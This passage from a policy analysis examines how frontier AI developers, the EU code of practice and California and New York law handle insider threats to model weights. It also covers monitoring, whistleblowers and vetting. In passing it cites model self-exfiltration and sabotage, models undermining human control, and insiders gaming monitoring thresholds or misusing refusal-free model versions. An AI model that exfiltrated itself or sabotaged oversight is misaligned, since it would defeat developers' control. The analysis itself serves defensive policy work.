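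The delay is better evidence of concern than a promise would be, because a delay loses a company money and time in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in explaining the delay, Amodei did not say which attackers the company had in mind, so the decision does not show that Anthropic now tries to stop sophisticated insiders. In six weeks, a company could remove exceptions to its access rules or tighten an egress limit, but it could hardly build a serious vetting programme.

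### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose as Anthropic's policy. Delaney and colleagues quote from both about risks from inside a company. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0, published in September 2025.

| Developer | Published position | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 covers basic insiders, and AI will search development logs for concerning behaviour by any insider | ASL-3 still excluded sophisticated insiders in February 2026, and the log search is a plan |
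| OpenAI | Safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models | The wording sets no level of access or skill that the safeguards must withstand |
| Google DeepMind | Example measures for "high-stakes internal deployments" of a model that might undermine human control | The passage concerns a misbehaving model, not a disloyal employee |

OpenAI's wording is broader than Anthropic's because it excludes no insiders, but a breach of it would be harder to prove. If an engineer with full access stole a model, Anthropic could point to its exclusion, while OpenAI could argue that it had aimed for robust safeguards and fallen short.

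OpenAI also promises extra security during development for models that reach or are likely to reach its "Critical" level of capability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the principle but criticizes the lack of detail about the extra measures. Some internal models may never undergo the tests that would trigger these measures. A version built for safety research, with its refusals removed, might be more dangerous in an insider's hands than the public product and still fall below the Critical threshold.

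A company's practice can be stricter than its published policy. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" around parts of its offices and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring. Neither company has an obligation to the public to keep these measures, and either could drop them without announcing it.

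### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Its measures against human insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights.

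Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Developers that have not signed must still show that they comply with the Act, but they can do so in another way.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the code. The duty to protect against insider threats doesn't distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may conflict with it. The company could reply that two-party approval, expiring access and monitoring protect against people with access to the weights, even if it doesn't claim they are enough. Whether a regulator would accept this depends on how much protection the duty requires, which its wording doesn't specify.

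### California, New York and federal law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The clause therefore covers tampering as well as theft. Because it omits algorithmic insights, it does not cover a researcher who explains a secret training method to a rival.

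Developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use" of their models, and report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical. Both laws require a company to follow the plan it publishes, but neither sets a minimum standard for it. A developer that promised only annual phishing training would have to provide that training, but might have no further duty under the clause on weights.

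SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As signed, the law counts the theft of a model's weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied a model for a foreign government and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty under that provision to tell California. The EU code's reporting rule may be more useful in that case, if the developer has signed the code.

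Older federal laws apply mainly to the insider. Prosecutors used trade secret law against Ding and have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan under the Wiretap Act. These laws can deter a thief, but they do not specify whom an employer must vet or how many people may open a checkpoint. Trade secret law does give companies an indirect reason to restrict access, as the dispute over Google's documents showed.

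### Confidential evidence for regulators

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that developers give regulators a separate, confidential account of their defences against insiders. Developers would submit this account whenever they started using a substantially riskier model internally, and update it quarterly. The researchers are concerned about the period before release, when staff have a model that outsiders have neither seen nor tested. For example, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

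During such a period, an insider can do harm without stealing anything. Some employees use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, to measure what a model can do. One of them could ask such a version for help with a cyberattack.

The proposed evidence covers means, motive and opportunity. For means, the company would compare its internal model's capabilities with those already publicly available. For motive, it would describe its background checks, breaches of security rules and the number of people its insider programme had flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allowed. For opportunity, it would report how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including to helpful-only versions and the weights of retired models. It would also submit the results of tests in which someone plays an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

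Publishing these details could help an attacker. An employee who knew the monitoring software's criteria for flagging people could stay below the threshold. An intelligence service could use the vetting criteria to prepare an applicant who would pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests for the same reason. In these tests, hired attackers look for weaknesses.

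Confidentiality has drawbacks too. A company with weak defences can use it to avoid embarrassment, and the regulator's copy becomes another target, exposed to the regulator's own insiders. The proposal also depends on regulators having staff who can judge the evidence, as its authors concede.

Outside reviewers could check some of a company's insider controls. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer to examine its risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewer reads a nearly complete version and publishes an opinion, including on whether the omissions were reasonable. A reviewer could similarly confirm, for instance, that a company's two-party rule has no standing exceptions, without revealing how the rule works.

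### Monitoring and whistleblowers

In the logs, an employee who collects internal messages to prove that the company ignored a safety problem may look just like a thief, because both open files outside their usual work and may copy them. If AI searches every log for concerning behaviour, staff may decide it is safer not to look into a problem. Managers could also use an insider threat programme to find out who spoke to a regulator.

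Anthropic's policy gives some protection to staff who report suspected breaches of it. They can report anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates. It also promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

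California's SB 53 adds whistleblower protection that a company cannot withdraw. It forbids developers to punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who found the same evidence might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

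Anonymity is also hard to guarantee on a monitored laptop. If the company logs every page an employee opens, the security team may be able to identify who used the reporting form. A company could host the form on an outside service, leave visits to it unlogged, and require a board member's approval before anyone searches a whistleblower's activity. Investigators could still pursue someone who copied model weights, because a whistleblower rarely needs the weights as evidence.

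Monitoring also affects the privacy of employees who have nothing to report. The stricter of RAND's proposed levels cover travel, relationships and social media. A company can limit the intrusion by applying such rules only to people who can reach its most sensitive work, which also makes the alarms more reliable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends regularly asking staff how stricter security would affect their work and where they would accept it. Staff may still dislike searches, but they are less likely to evade a rule whose purpose they understand.

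### Vetting and nationality

Governments and companies may be tempted to treat foreign nationality as a sign of disloyalty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. Taken literally, the order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers as well as its foreign customers.

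US law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. It also protects permanent residents, refugees and some others from being rejected because they are not citizens. Employers may require citizenship for a job if a law, regulation or government contract does. A developer that does classified work could therefore restrict some jobs to citizens, but it could not lawfully reject every applicant born in China because of a general fear of espionage.

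Supporters of stricter vetting reply that a foreign government can threaten relatives who live under its control. That is a good reason to ask people about such pressure directly rather than judge them by nationality. Screening by nationality would not have caught the spies Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, who were both American citizens.

Suppose 40% of a company's researchers are foreign nationals, and each is twice as likely as a citizen to betray it. Excluding all of them would remove about 57% of the expected betrayals, but the company would lose 40% of its research staff. Cutting the number of people who can open the weights from 50 to five, without regard to nationality, would remove 90% of the expected betrayals among those with access. Exclusion does worse even though the doubled risk is an assumption chosen to favour it.

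A fairer vetting programme asks everyone with the same access the same questions about outside jobs, debts, threats and undisclosed contacts. It lets people correct mistakes and appeal to someone outside the security team. These questions would still affect some groups more than others, since people with family abroad have more contacts to declare. A company can reduce the harm by making clear that declaring a contact does not count against anyone.

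### Standards that developers can rewrite

A company that sets its own standard can also relax it. Anthropic's change to the definition of an insider is one example, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes another from the same month. It reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a requirement from its 2023 policy, which was to define the next level of safeguards before developing models that needed the current one. After publication, Obsolete added a further response from the company and noted that a marked-up version of the policy did discuss the change. Anthropic had recorded in its change log in March 2025 that it was dropping the commitment because it thought the rule added needless complexity.

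The February 2026 rewrite went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may be correct, but every developer can make the same argument, and none will pause if they all do.

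Anthropic can reply that a fixed standard would go out of date as models and attackers change. It publishes each revision with a list of differences, and the board has to approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission. It also says it will try not to lower its goals just because it has failed to reach them. The delayed training run is some evidence that the company will accept setbacks that no binding rule requires. These measures don't prevent it from relaxing a standard, but they make it difficult to do so unnoticed.

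SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the current version of the framework it publishes under the law, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise about insiders in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not automatically enforceable by California. Anyone who wants to rely on that promise has to check whether it also appears in the SB 53 framework.
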